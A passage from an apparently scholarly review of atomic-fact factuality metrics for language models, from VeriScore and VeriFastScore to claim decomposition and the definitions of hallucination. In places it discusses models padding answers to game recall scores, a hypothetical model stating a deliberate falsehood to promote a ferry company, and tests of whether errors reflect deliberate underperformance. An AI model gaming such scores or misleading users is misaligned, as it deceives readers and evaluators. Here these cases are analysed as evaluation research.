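Some later papers compute recall from all claims, not just supported ones. *FactAlign* does this in its published formula, which divides the total number of claims by K. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same change and presents the recall term as a safeguard against gaming. Under the changed formula, padding raises the score more. In the example above, adding 30 mostly unsupported claims would raise it from 0.64 to 0.79, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 under the original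 formula. The metric called "F1@K" may therefore reward different behaviour in different papers.

### Extracting only verifiable claims

VeriScore keeps SAFE's web search and F1@K but extracts claims differently. Song and colleagues object that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as a checkable fact. A sentence comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape would go to the search engine, and the score would fall when the search found no support. VeriScore extracts only "verifiable claims", each describing a single event or state with the details of time, place or relation that identify it. It is meant to skip advice, fiction and opinion.

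The extraction model receives one marked sentence at a time, with the question, up to three preceding sentences and up to one following sentence. This context lets it replace pronouns with names as it extracts claims, so VeriScore doesn't need SAFE's separate revision step. VeriScore then runs one search per claim, using the claim itself as the query, and collects the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. A second model labels each claim as supported or unsupported, where "unsupported" includes claims that the results don't address.

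K is the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts per answer, across all the tested models in a given domain. In the published comparison it ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact. This is less arbitrary than a fixed 64 or 178, but it makes a model's score depend on how much the other models write. If researchers added several models that write long answers, K would rise, and a concise model's score could fall even though its answers had not changed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalises short, direct answers when other models add background information.

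To test the extraction step, three people compared VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for 15 texts from each of eight sources, including biographies, history questions, web pages and short stories. For each text, they chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and found the choice difficult in 19 of those. They preferred VeriScore's lists by a clear margin even for biographies, for which SAFE's prompt was originally written.

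The result is lopsided enough to be convincing, with two reservations. The raters applied the criterion that VeriScore was designed to meet. To save time, the researchers also ran SAFE without its relevance check, which would have removed some of the tautologies and non-claims, but also some good claims.

Raters commented that SAFE often splits sentences too finely, which directly affects precision. From one statement about Longwood House it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the praise is unfounded, the sentence still scores half. Other extracted claims were trivial, such as "3.2 is a number", or too vague to check, such as "All My Sons has key themes". Trivial claims are easy to support, so they raise precision, and they also count towards completeness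 under F1@K.

Splitting too little also causes problems. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that one strengthened the other. Such claims are common in explanations. In samples of 200, claims from GPT-4's answers to "explain like I'm five" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biography claims. A search snippet rarely covers all the parts of a long claim and the link between them, so VeriScore tends to mark such claims as unsupported. A model that explains causes is therefore likely to get a lower precision score than one that lists dates.

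Song and colleagues used VeriScore to compare 16 models on prompts from six domains. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5 percent, but the ranking varied by domain. On biographies, GPT-4o scored 56.7 and Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model, scored 30.0. On the chatbot requests, Mistral 7B had the highest score, 54.8, against 51.5 for GPT-4o. With only 50 prompts per domain, small differences like this one may be noise, but Mistral's move from 27 points behind to slightly ahead probably isn't. A model's score on biographies is therefore a poor guide to its factuality in other domains.

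Answer length can greatly affect a model's score. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 56.0 percent, while the November version averaged 43.5 percent. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to recall, because the newer version wrote about 9 sentences per answer and the older one about 16. A reader who saw only the final scores might conclude that the newer model made more things up.

### Faster checking

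Prompting commercial models to run VeriScore on 400 answers from GPT-4o cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained two small open models to extract and check the claims instead. That removed most of the cost, but scoring was still slow. Rajendhran and colleagues calculate that a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and requires 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the checking model. This takes about 100 seconds, which is tolerable for a one-off comparison of models but not for training, which may require scoring many thousands of answers.

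Their alternative, VeriFastScore, runs one search per sentence and puts all the results, about 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments), into a single prompt with the answer. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on VeriScore's output, then lists the claims and verdicts in one pass. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall, and the two systems' scores correlate at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of a dozen models. GPT-4o, given the same task with three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33.

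The agreement is weaker for single claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66 percent of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave a different verdict on 18 percent, and missed 15 percent. As with FActScore's estimator, the averages are more reliable than the individual verdicts. The comparison measures how well VeriFastScore imitates VeriScore, so any systematic error in VeriScore would carry over without lowering the correlation. In the only check against human judgment, which was small, one of the researchers reviewed 401 claims from 21 answers. The researcher found no invented claims and generally accurate verdicts, but VeriFastScore had missed claims in 29 percent of the answers.

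### Why longer answers are less precise

A score that rewards completeness encourages longer answers, which two studies suggest are less precise. Min and colleagues found more errors late in a biography than early in it. Zhao and colleagues later tested the effect of length more directly by asking GPT-4o for answers of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words on the same subjects and checking them with BAFE. For biographies, precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 at 200 and 90.5 at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

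They then tested three possible causes. One was that early errors lead to more errors, as Min and colleagues had suggested. To test this, they altered the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The remaining sentences were 91.2 percent precise after the altered opening and 90.8 percent after the original one. In ordinary biographies, an unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported too, but the effect disappeared after that. The experiment may understate the problem if most of the planted errors were as minor as a wrong birthday, because a more serious error, such as the wrong profession, might lead to many more.

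A second possibility was that models lose accuracy because they have more text to keep track of. To test this, the researchers asked for a section on a person's early life followed by 200 words on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the second only from 92.5 to 92.3 percent.

The remaining explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion", is that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to fill the remaining space with less reliable details. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two topics. For a fair comparison, the researchers combined answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 86.0 percent when GPT-4o wrote at length about early life and career separately, and 88.3 percent when it divided its words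 between them. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains, from 2.3 to 2.9 points.

These results fit facts exhaustion better than the other two explanations, at least for GPT-4o, the only model in the study. They do not establish that the model was less confident about the later details, because the researchers measured only accuracy. Confidence matters for honesty because a model that keeps the same assured tone after its reliable knowledge has run out is misrepresenting what it knows, whereas one that has learned some false facts about obscure matters is making sincere mistakes.

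Precision falls too little for F1@K to favour short answers. If the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, the figures for biographies imply that about 89.5 percent of the facts in the additional 400 words were supported. While an answer has fewer than K supported facts, an extra claim never needs more than a 50 percent chance of being supported to raise the expected score. A developer who selected for F1@K would therefore prefer the 500-word biography to the 100-word one until the longer one contained K supported facts, even though its error rate is almost twice as high.

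### Current use

Developers have adopted parts of these metrics more often than the complete procedures. OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-5 used LongFact's prompts alongside the FActScore biographies, but the hallucination rate it reported does not account for completeness. The models had lower hallucination rates on LongFact than on the biographies, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o was more precise about things than about people.

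Bang and colleagues, at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, adopted more of the method. LongWiki, a test in their *HalluLens*, uses VeriScore's prompts for extracting and checking claims, with K set at 32. They replace web search with Wikipedia because they want to measure whether a model's answers are consistent with its training data, which they assume includes Wikipedia. They also generate new questions for each evaluation so that models won't have seen them in training.

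LongWiki reports precision, recall and refusals alongside the combined score, so readers can see where the rankings diverge.

| Percent | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 84.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9 | 74.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.8 | 74.1 | 60.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku has the second-highest precision of the 13 models tested but only the fifth-highest F1@32. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a higher F1@32 because it writes more, although nearly half of its claims are unsupported. Bang and colleagues checked 500 of the pipeline's verdicts by hand and agreed with 76.8 percent. In 15.4 percent of cases, Wikipedia contained relevant evidence that the search step missed.

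In academic work VeriScore remains in use as a complete procedure, as in the 2026 study by Amatya and colleagues.

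## Hallucination defined as an unsupported claim

In the argument that a high score means a model is honest, Premise 2 is that an unsupported claim is the kind of failure that matters. Researchers often call such claims hallucinations. Song and colleagues, for example, equate high factual precision with "low hallucination". The word suggests that a model has made something up, but a checker may also reject a claim because the search failed or the claim is too vague to check.

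### How many unsupported claims are false

When Song and colleagues developed VeriScore, they asked three people to check 320 claims from models' answers against search results. The checkers labelled a claim "supported" if the results backed every part of it, "contradicted" if the results conflicted with at least one part, and "inconclusive" if the results lacked information about some part or conflicted with each other about it.

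| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, evidence silent on some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, evidence conflicts | 7 | 2.2% |

Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single category, "unsupported", because contradictions were so rare. The search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 unsupported claims, or 6 percent. The team also found that language models checked claims less accurately with three labels than with two.

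This merger greatly lowers the score. The precision of these 320 claims is 55 percent if inconclusive claims count as failures, and 95 percent (176 of 185) if they are excluded.

The higher figure is probably too generous. If a model invents a minor award for an obscure chemist, a search is unlikely to contradict it, because nobody lists the awards a chemist did not win. Invented claims therefore tend to be labeled inconclusive, as do true claims that few people have written about. Merging the labels catches the inventions but also counts poorly documented true claims as errors.

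Some of the claims were hard to settle for reasons unrelated to their truth. One mentioned a 2019 systematic review about nicotine without identifying it. Another stated that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and the checking model rejected it because no search result mentioned the tigers and the era together. A checker would need many documents to confirm that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge". Song and colleagues concede that their system often cannot show whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

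Min and colleagues found more outright contradictions when they examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI's biographies that human annotators had labelled Not-supported. In 13 cases, or 43 percent, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. One biography said the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, but Wikipedia gives the year as 2020.

Another seven facts were missing from pages where Min and colleagues would have expected to find them. How strongly an omission counts against a claim depends on the fact. Wikipedia's pages on the actress Julia Faye and the 1934 film *Cleopatra* do not mention each other, which is fair evidence that the film was not one of her notable ones. The page on the actor Kang Ji-hwan does not mention donations to charity, but this is weak evidence that he never made any.

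The remaining ten facts were a mixture:

- Five were subjective, such as the praise of Chadwick Boseman that PerplexityAI had copied.
- Three were annotation errors. One annotator rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms on the page about *Românul* but not on the page about Arbore.
- One was irrelevant to the biography.
- One repeated a mistake in Wikipedia itself, about how many awards a film had brought its director.

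Biographies are full of names and dates that Wikipedia states explicitly, and Min and colleagues' annotators could read whole pages instead of search snippets. This may explain why contradictions made up 43 percent of one sample and 6 percent of the other. Both samples are small, and the one from FActScore covers a single system, but together they suggest that the share of unsupported claims that are false varies widely with the subject and the evidence.

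### What researchers mean by hallucination

Bang and colleagues take an early definition from a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, who defined a hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source given to the model. This definition suits tasks such as summarising a document. A summary may contradict the document, which Ji and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination, or add something that cannot be checked against it, which they call an extrinsic one.

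Atomic-fact metrics count both, using Wikipedia or a set of search results in place of the document. But a model summarising a document is given the text, whereas a model writing a biography from memory is not given the reference source. Adding facts to a summary is a mistake because the user asked for a summary, but there is nothing inherently wrong with including a fact in a biography that is missing from Wikipedia.

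Other surveys broadened the definition to include conflict with real-world facts, so that a false claim is a hallucination even if the user supplied no document. Bang and colleagues object that this confuses hallucination with a lack of factuality. They prefer to check whether an answer is consistent with the model's training data or, if the user supplied a text, with that text.

Bang and colleagues use the Olympics to illustrate the difference between a hallucination and a factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and someone asks it in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If it answers that they were held in Tokyo in 2021, it is wrong, but Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination because the answer agrees with the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document that gives a false location for the 2024 Olympics and asks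 where they were held according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" has given the true location, but it has hallucinated because its answer contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues' definition is closer to what the model could have known, but it does not capture honesty either. They do not count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. A model could therefore repeat a debunked rumour without hallucinating, even if it gave the correct account whenever it was asked about the rumour directly. The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely see a model's training data. In practice, they also check whether Wikipedia supports each claim in their own LongWiki test.

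Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject the word "hallucination" because, they argue, it gives policymakers and the public the false idea that a model perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They also reject "lying", because lying and hallucinating both require some concern with the truth. They prefer "bullshit", which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without regard for truth. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar must keep track of the truth to hide it. A Language Log blog post about the paper, of the same title, quotes Frankfurt's point that bullshit "need not be false", since the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to.

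Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which is produced without concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it estimates which word is likely to come next, and its goal, if it has one, is to produce human-like text. They suggest more tentatively that it produces hard bullshit, because its designers made it appear to care about the truth.

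This argument applies equally to a model's true and false statements, so it can't identify the bad claims in an answer. It is also weaker for models trained on factuality scores, as in *FactAlign*, because their training has favoured claims that a reference source supports, whether or not the models care about truth. Other researchers have tried to measure indifference to truth directly, with a "Bullshit Index" that compares a model's statements with its beliefs.

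### Four claims about a ferry company

Four invented claims about Brandt Ferries show where the definitions diverge. The metric checks them against the company's annual report and the accident register.

- **A sincere mistake.** The model says that Brandt began its services in 1972. The correct year is 1974, but a newspaper article in the training data gives 1972, and the model repeats that year whenever anyone asks.
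- **A lucky guess.** The model says that Brandt's largest ship holds 400 passengers. Nothing in its training data gives the capacity, and it would offer a different number if asked again. The annual report happens to confirm 400.
- **A deliberate falsehood.** A user tells the model to promote the company, and it says that Brandt has never lost a ship. When someone asks neutrally, it describes the capsizing.
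- **An undocumented truth.** The model says that Brandt's founder once worked as a lighthouse keeper. This is true and comes from an old interview in the training data, but neither reference source mentions it.

In the table, "yes" in the first four columns means the claim is a hallucination under that column's definition. The last column shows whether the model said something it does not believe, which is dishonesty in the narrow sense.

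| Claim | Unsupported by the reference | False | Departs from the training data | Indifferent to truth | Not believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lucky guess | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Deliberate falsehood | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Undocumented truth | yes | no | no | no | no |

The "indifferent to truth" column applies Frankfurt's idea the way one would to a human speaker. Hicks and colleagues would presumably put "yes" in all four rows.

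An atomic-fact metric scores the sincere mistake and the deliberate falsehood the same. Telling them apart requires checking how the model answers the same question when it is asked neutrally, so better evidence about ferries would not help. The metric marks the lucky guess as supported, although the model had no settled belief about the ship's capacity and its next guess will probably be wrong. Training a model on such a score therefore rewards guessing. The metric also marks the undocumented truth as unsupported, even though the model believes it and has good grounds for it.

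The metric and the last column match only for the deliberate falsehood. These cases were chosen to distinguish the definitions, so they don't show how often the two differ in practice. In an ordinary answer, most claims are probably both believed and supported.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which proposes a behavioural measure of "epistemic honesty", criticises hallucination research for relying on whether an output is correct, because this puts a confident error and a suitably uncertain one in the same category. Some researchers avoid this problem by reserving "hallucination" for confident errors.

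### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

A model may get a fact wrong because it never learned it, or despite being able to answer correctly in other circumstances. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) developed a test to separate these two cases, using short trivia and search-engine questions with known answers and three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

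Each model first answered every question six times after seeing three worked examples. Simhi and colleagues classed a question as known to the model if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong. They set aside the rest, which made up less than 6 percent of the questions.

They then asked the known questions again with different prompts:

- **Truthful:** the prompt tells the model to be factual and precise.
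- **Persona:** the request is written in the voice of a particular character.
- **Alice and Bob:** a weak student called Bob needs only half marks to pass a hard test, and the text contains typing errors.
- **Snowballing:** the prompt includes three questions with wrong answers.

The models now wrongly answered between 4 and 24 percent of the questions they had answered correctly all six times. Snowballing caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be truthful caused some. Under that instruction, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

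Simhi and colleagues next added a sentence to the prompt asking for factual answers regardless of problems in the text. This corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2 percent of those on unknown questions. The gap supports the distinction, although some of it follows from how the questions were selected. A model usually answers the known questions correctly, so almost any change to the prompt might restore some right answers.

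*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) added prompts that resemble ordinary users' requests. With these prompts, the same three models got 4 to 11 percent of the known questions wrong. The researchers also tested steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should mainly help where the model already has the answer. On the trivia questions, it corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7 percent of the errors from ignorance. The difference was consistent across models and prompts, though most errors of both kinds remained.

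Certainty did not reliably distinguish errors from correct answers. Of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, between 9 and 43 percent were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

Simhi and colleagues call errors despite knowledge "dishonest" hallucinations, following *Truthful AI*. This is reasonable in the narrow sense of honesty, since the model's answer differs from the one it consistently gives elsewhere. But calling these errors lies would be a stretch. They look more like slips by someone who would remember the answer if asked differently. If the models were underperforming on purpose, they should have made far more errors with the Alice and Bob prompts, which suggested that half marks were enough, than with the truthful prompts, which demanded accuracy. The error rate was less than three percentage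 points higher.

Errors despite knowledge were also a minority in these small models, which usually erred because they did not know the answer. The published figures imply that, with the realistic prompts, errors despite knowledge made up roughly 4 to 10 percent of all errors once the questions in the middle range are excluded.

That may no longer be true of the most capable models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They separated having a fact stored, which they call encoding, from being able to recall it. For each question q, let g(q) be the share of a model's gradable answers that are correct. Then:

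- The model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact.
- The model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction.

The two directions differ in which part of the fact is missing. In one direction, the question might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?", and in the other, "Where did Oasis play its first gig?"

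GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first, and still failed on 11 to 12 percent with reasoning. Failures to recall an encoded fact accounted for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors.

Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6 percent from the popular pages and 63.3 percent from the obscure ones. Low factual precision on obscure people, which Min and colleagues found in 2023, may therefore have a different cause in newer models. A model that gets an obscure politician's career wrong may have stored the right information but failed to recall it.

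The definitions push the results in this direction. A model is counted as encoding a fact if it succeeds on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but as not "knowing" the fact if it fails any one of the four ordinary questions. Calderon and colleagues also tested only short answers and facts from Wikipedia. Still, the models' recall improved substantially when they reasoned first, which would be surprising if the information were missing. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded.

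These recall failures differ from the errors despite knowledge studied by Simhi and colleagues, who started with questions a model reliably answered and changed the prompt until it failed. Calderon and colleagues include facts that a model may never state correctly when asked an ordinary question. If a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally, a wrong answer caused by a recall failure may be a sincere report of that belief, even though the right answer is stored somewhere in the model.

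### Harm to the reader

An atomic-fact metric doesn't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that is guessing or lying, and for some purposes it doesn't need to. If a passenger boards an unsafe ferry because a model said it had passed inspection, the danger is the same in all three cases. The passenger can't examine the model's beliefs but can look for evidence about the ferry. An encyclopedia editor may also have good reason to remove an unsupported claim that happens to be true, because readers couldn't check it.

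This is a good defence of measuring factual precision, but it only partly supports premise 2. False claims cause the harm, and many unsupported claims may be true. Learning that Brandt's founder kept a lighthouse does not harm a passenger. Deleting every unsupported claim could even do harm, for example by removing a true warning that appeared only in a local newspaper.

The cause of an error also affects what else is likely to go wrong. A model that has learned the wrong founding date will probably repeat it, but the mistake gives little reason to distrust what it says about safety. A model that conceals a capsizing to promote a company may conceal other facts that would put customers off, and those are often the facts customers most need. The remedies also differ. Giving the model a search engine might correct the founding date, but it would not make the model disclose a capsizing it already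 knows about.

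## True claims that form a false account

According to premise 3, an answer gives a true account if each of its claims is true. Anyone who uses an atomic-fact score to judge a whole answer relies on this premise. It holds for a plain list, because joining true statements with "and" produces a true statement. But answers are rarely plain lists. Their sentences refer to one another, put events in order and give reasons, and decomposition can discard all of this before any claim is checked.

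### What splitting removes

Suppose a model writes, "Brandt cancelled its winter service in 2023 because it could not find enough crew." A splitter might turn this into three atomic claims:

- Brandt cancelled its winter service.
- The cancellation took place in 2023.
- Brandt could not find enough crew.

Suppose the company really was short of crew, but cancelled the service because its ships had failed an inspection. All three claims would pass, even though the sentence gives a false reason. Splitting the sentence removed the word "because". It also removed the date of the crew shortage, so evidence of a shortage in 2019 might count as support.

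Splitting a text into atomic facts can also remove attributions and hedges such as "probably". If the model had written that the chairman blamed a crew shortage, a splitter might extract only "Brandt had a crew shortage". The metric would then count an accurate report of the chairman's false excuse as an error.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines cases where a checking model judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after it was split into claims. Some splits left out context, including causal, comparative and contrastive links. Others used vague references such as "this event", repeated the same information in several claims, or changed the original meaning. The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for these errors in four datasets. FActScore's splits were more often redundant, while VeriScore's more often left out context. VeriScore is designed to skip statements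 that nobody can check, so some of its omissions are probably deliberate.

### How the score depends on the split

A text's score also depends on how it is split into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) used six methods to split the biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study. They used the same checker each time, but the average FActScore varied with the method.

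"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" introduces DecompScore to compare methods of splitting text into claims. The score is the average number of claims per biography that the original sentences support, and it ranged from 20.0 for the coarsest method to 42.3 for the paper's own. That method draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the simplest facts are properties of single things or relations between things. The researchers rewrote FActScore's 21 worked examples by hand to follow this rule. The examples seem to matter more than the instructions, because two prompts with the same examples and different instructions gave almost identical splits.

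Some splitters produced claims that were not in the original text. One method, based on grammatical analysis, turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". It also derived "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The original sentences supported only 86 percent of this method's claims. A metric that uses such a splitter counts the splitter's errors against the model under test.

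Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This removes a splitter's additions but cannot restore information lost in the splitting. DecompScore has the same limitation because it rewards splitters for producing more faithful claims, and a splitter could double their number while dropping every "because" in the text.

### Putting the context back

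A claim has to be small for the checker to locate an error precisely, but it also needs enough context to have a definite meaning. Several methods try to meet both requirements. One of these methods, Molecular Facts (Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett, 2024), prompts a language model to list what is ambiguous in a claim and then add as little as possible to resolve the ambiguity. If two people share a name, the revised claim might include the person's profession.

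Adding context causes problems of its own. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, illustrate them with an inaccurate biography that calls Quentin Tarantino "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". The result depends on when the context is added:

- **Splitting only** gives three claims. That he was a director and that he was highly influential both pass, and that he worked in 1930s cinema fails. The score is 2 out of 3.
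- **Splitting, then adding context** puts the 1930s into all three claims, so all three fail. The score is 0 out of 3.
- **Adding context, then splitting** gives four claims, one of which repeats from an earlier sentence that Tarantino is an American filmmaker. The score is 3 out of 4.

Their remedy, DnDScore, gives the checker both the short claim and a version with context. The checker must judge only the short claim and use the added context to interpret it. The table shows average scores, in percent, for the same 12 models' biographies under different procedures.

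| Procedure | Claim checked by itself | Claim checked with separate context (DnDScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | 33.0 | 41.5 |
| Split, then add context | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| Add context, then split | 44.6 | 61.5 |
| Do both in one step | 47.7 | 51.6 |

The highest score is almost twice the lowest, and repeated or uninformative claims explain little of the difference. Filtering them out lowered the highest score only from 61.5 to 59.2 and the lowest from 33.0 to 32.3. Context may help the checker recognise true claims, but it may also make a weak checker more lenient, and the checker here was a small version of LLaMA. The averages alone can't show which procedure is the most accurate.

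Other researchers have focused on testing how well a text is split into claims. Claimify, a framework that Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson published in 2025, tests whether the text entails each claim, whether each claim makes sense alone, and whether the claims together cover the text. Unlike DecompScore, the coverage test can penalise a splitter for losing information.

TriQua, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, keeps context attached to the claim but scores it separately. Each claim has a core of subject, relation and object, such as "France – has population of – 64.5 million". Qualifiers add details, in this case that the figure is for 2026 and excludes overseas departments. The checker marks which parts are wrong, counting the core and each qualifier as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, the claim scores 2 out of 3. VeriScore would extract the whole statement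 as one claim and give it zero.

Qualifiers can also record a cause, a sequence or the origin of a statement, so TriQua could keep both the "because" and the chairman in the ferry examples. It is the most direct attempt among the methods described here to preserve what splitting removes. With each of five checking models, TriQua's scores on the 157 human-labelled ChatGPT biographies were slightly closer to the human scores than VeriScore's were. However, a qualifier can modify only the core of its own claim, not another qualifier, and longer sentences in the researchers' tests sometimes broke this rule.

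### When splitting helps a checker

If splitting a text into claims loses so much, a checker might do better with the whole text. Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches using balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50 percent.

A checking model called MiniCheck judged statements from Wikipedia with 80.0 percent accuracy without splitting them into shorter claims. Its accuracy fell to 74.7 percent with VeriScore's splits and 71.1 percent with FActScore's. The weaker AlignScore model improved from 54.8 percent without splitting to 56.9 percent with FActScore's splits. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but each one adds a chance of an error in splitting or search, and a strong checker benefits less from easier claims.

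Revising the splits can repair some of the damage. With GPT-4o mini as the checker, balanced accuracy on a set of ChatGPT's answers was 65.3 percent without splitting and 57.9 percent with FActScore's splits. It rose to 67.0 percent when a model reviewed the splits for the errors listed above and revised them.

TriQua's own tests show that splitting claims can still make verification worse with recent models. Liu and colleagues gave two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 short claims with the relevant evidence. The larger version reached an F1 of 86.2 percent on unsplit claims, 85.9 with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. The smaller version scored 87.6, 83.5 and 82.5, respectively. Part of the difference arises because TriQua rejects a whole claim if any part of it fails.

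Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested when splitting a claim helps to verify it. They collected 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the passages of news articles that justified the label. The researchers then asked one model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whether each original claim was true or false, leaving out those that remained unverified.

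| What the model received with the claim | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | 0.564 |
| Labelled sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Labelled sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Unlabelled sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Only the third arrangement clearly beat the unsplit claim. The gain from repeated evidence was small enough to be due to chance. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, unlabelled sub-claims with repeated evidence lowered F1 by 0.067. Sub-claims therefore helped when each had its own matched evidence and a reliable label, at least for this model.

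The best result is roughly an upper limit, because the model was given human labels showing which parts were true. When Qwen3-14B had to predict those labels itself, on a smaller test set, its F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Atomic-fact metrics similarly rely on predicted labels. VeriScore searches separately for each claim, which resembles matched evidence, but nobody confirms that the results fit the claim or that the verdict is right.

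The model misjudged many of the claims even with correct labels for every part. This is some evidence for premise 3, but a clean test would need texts whose parts are all true, and about a third of the sub-claims in the dataset were unverified. A stronger model might also have combined the labels better.

### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, produced such texts by asking models about people who share a name. In one case, Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia lists a swimmer named Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of the same name who died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but each of its claims is true of some Dick Hanley, and its FActScore is 100 percent.

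FActScore's program normally searches a single page chosen in advance, which would prevent this mistake. But its formula counts a claim as supported if anything in the reference source supports it, and Chiang and Lee applied it to all the pages for a name. A metric that relies on web search has the same risk, because the results for a common name may describe several people.

The researchers picked 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five Wikipedia passages, often about different people, and a language model wrote a biography from them. The model could see the page titles, which often distinguish namesakes by profession.

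To score the results, Chiang and Lee devised D-FActScore, which works as follows:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, as FActScore does.
2. Put facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person.
3. Link each group to the one Wikipedia page that fits it best.
4. Check every fact in the group against that page only.

D-FActScore is the share of facts that pass. The Hanley biography forms a single group. If it is linked to the swimmer's page, the footballer's date of death fails, and if linked to the footballer's page, the swimmer's date of birth fails. Another biography combined the explorer John Hemming with two of his namesakes, giving him one man's school and another's physics degree. It scored 100 percent on FActScore and 71 percent on D-FActScore.

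Three annotators calculated both scores by hand for 100 biographies from each of three models. Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 splits and groups the facts and ChatGPT checks them.

| Percent | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
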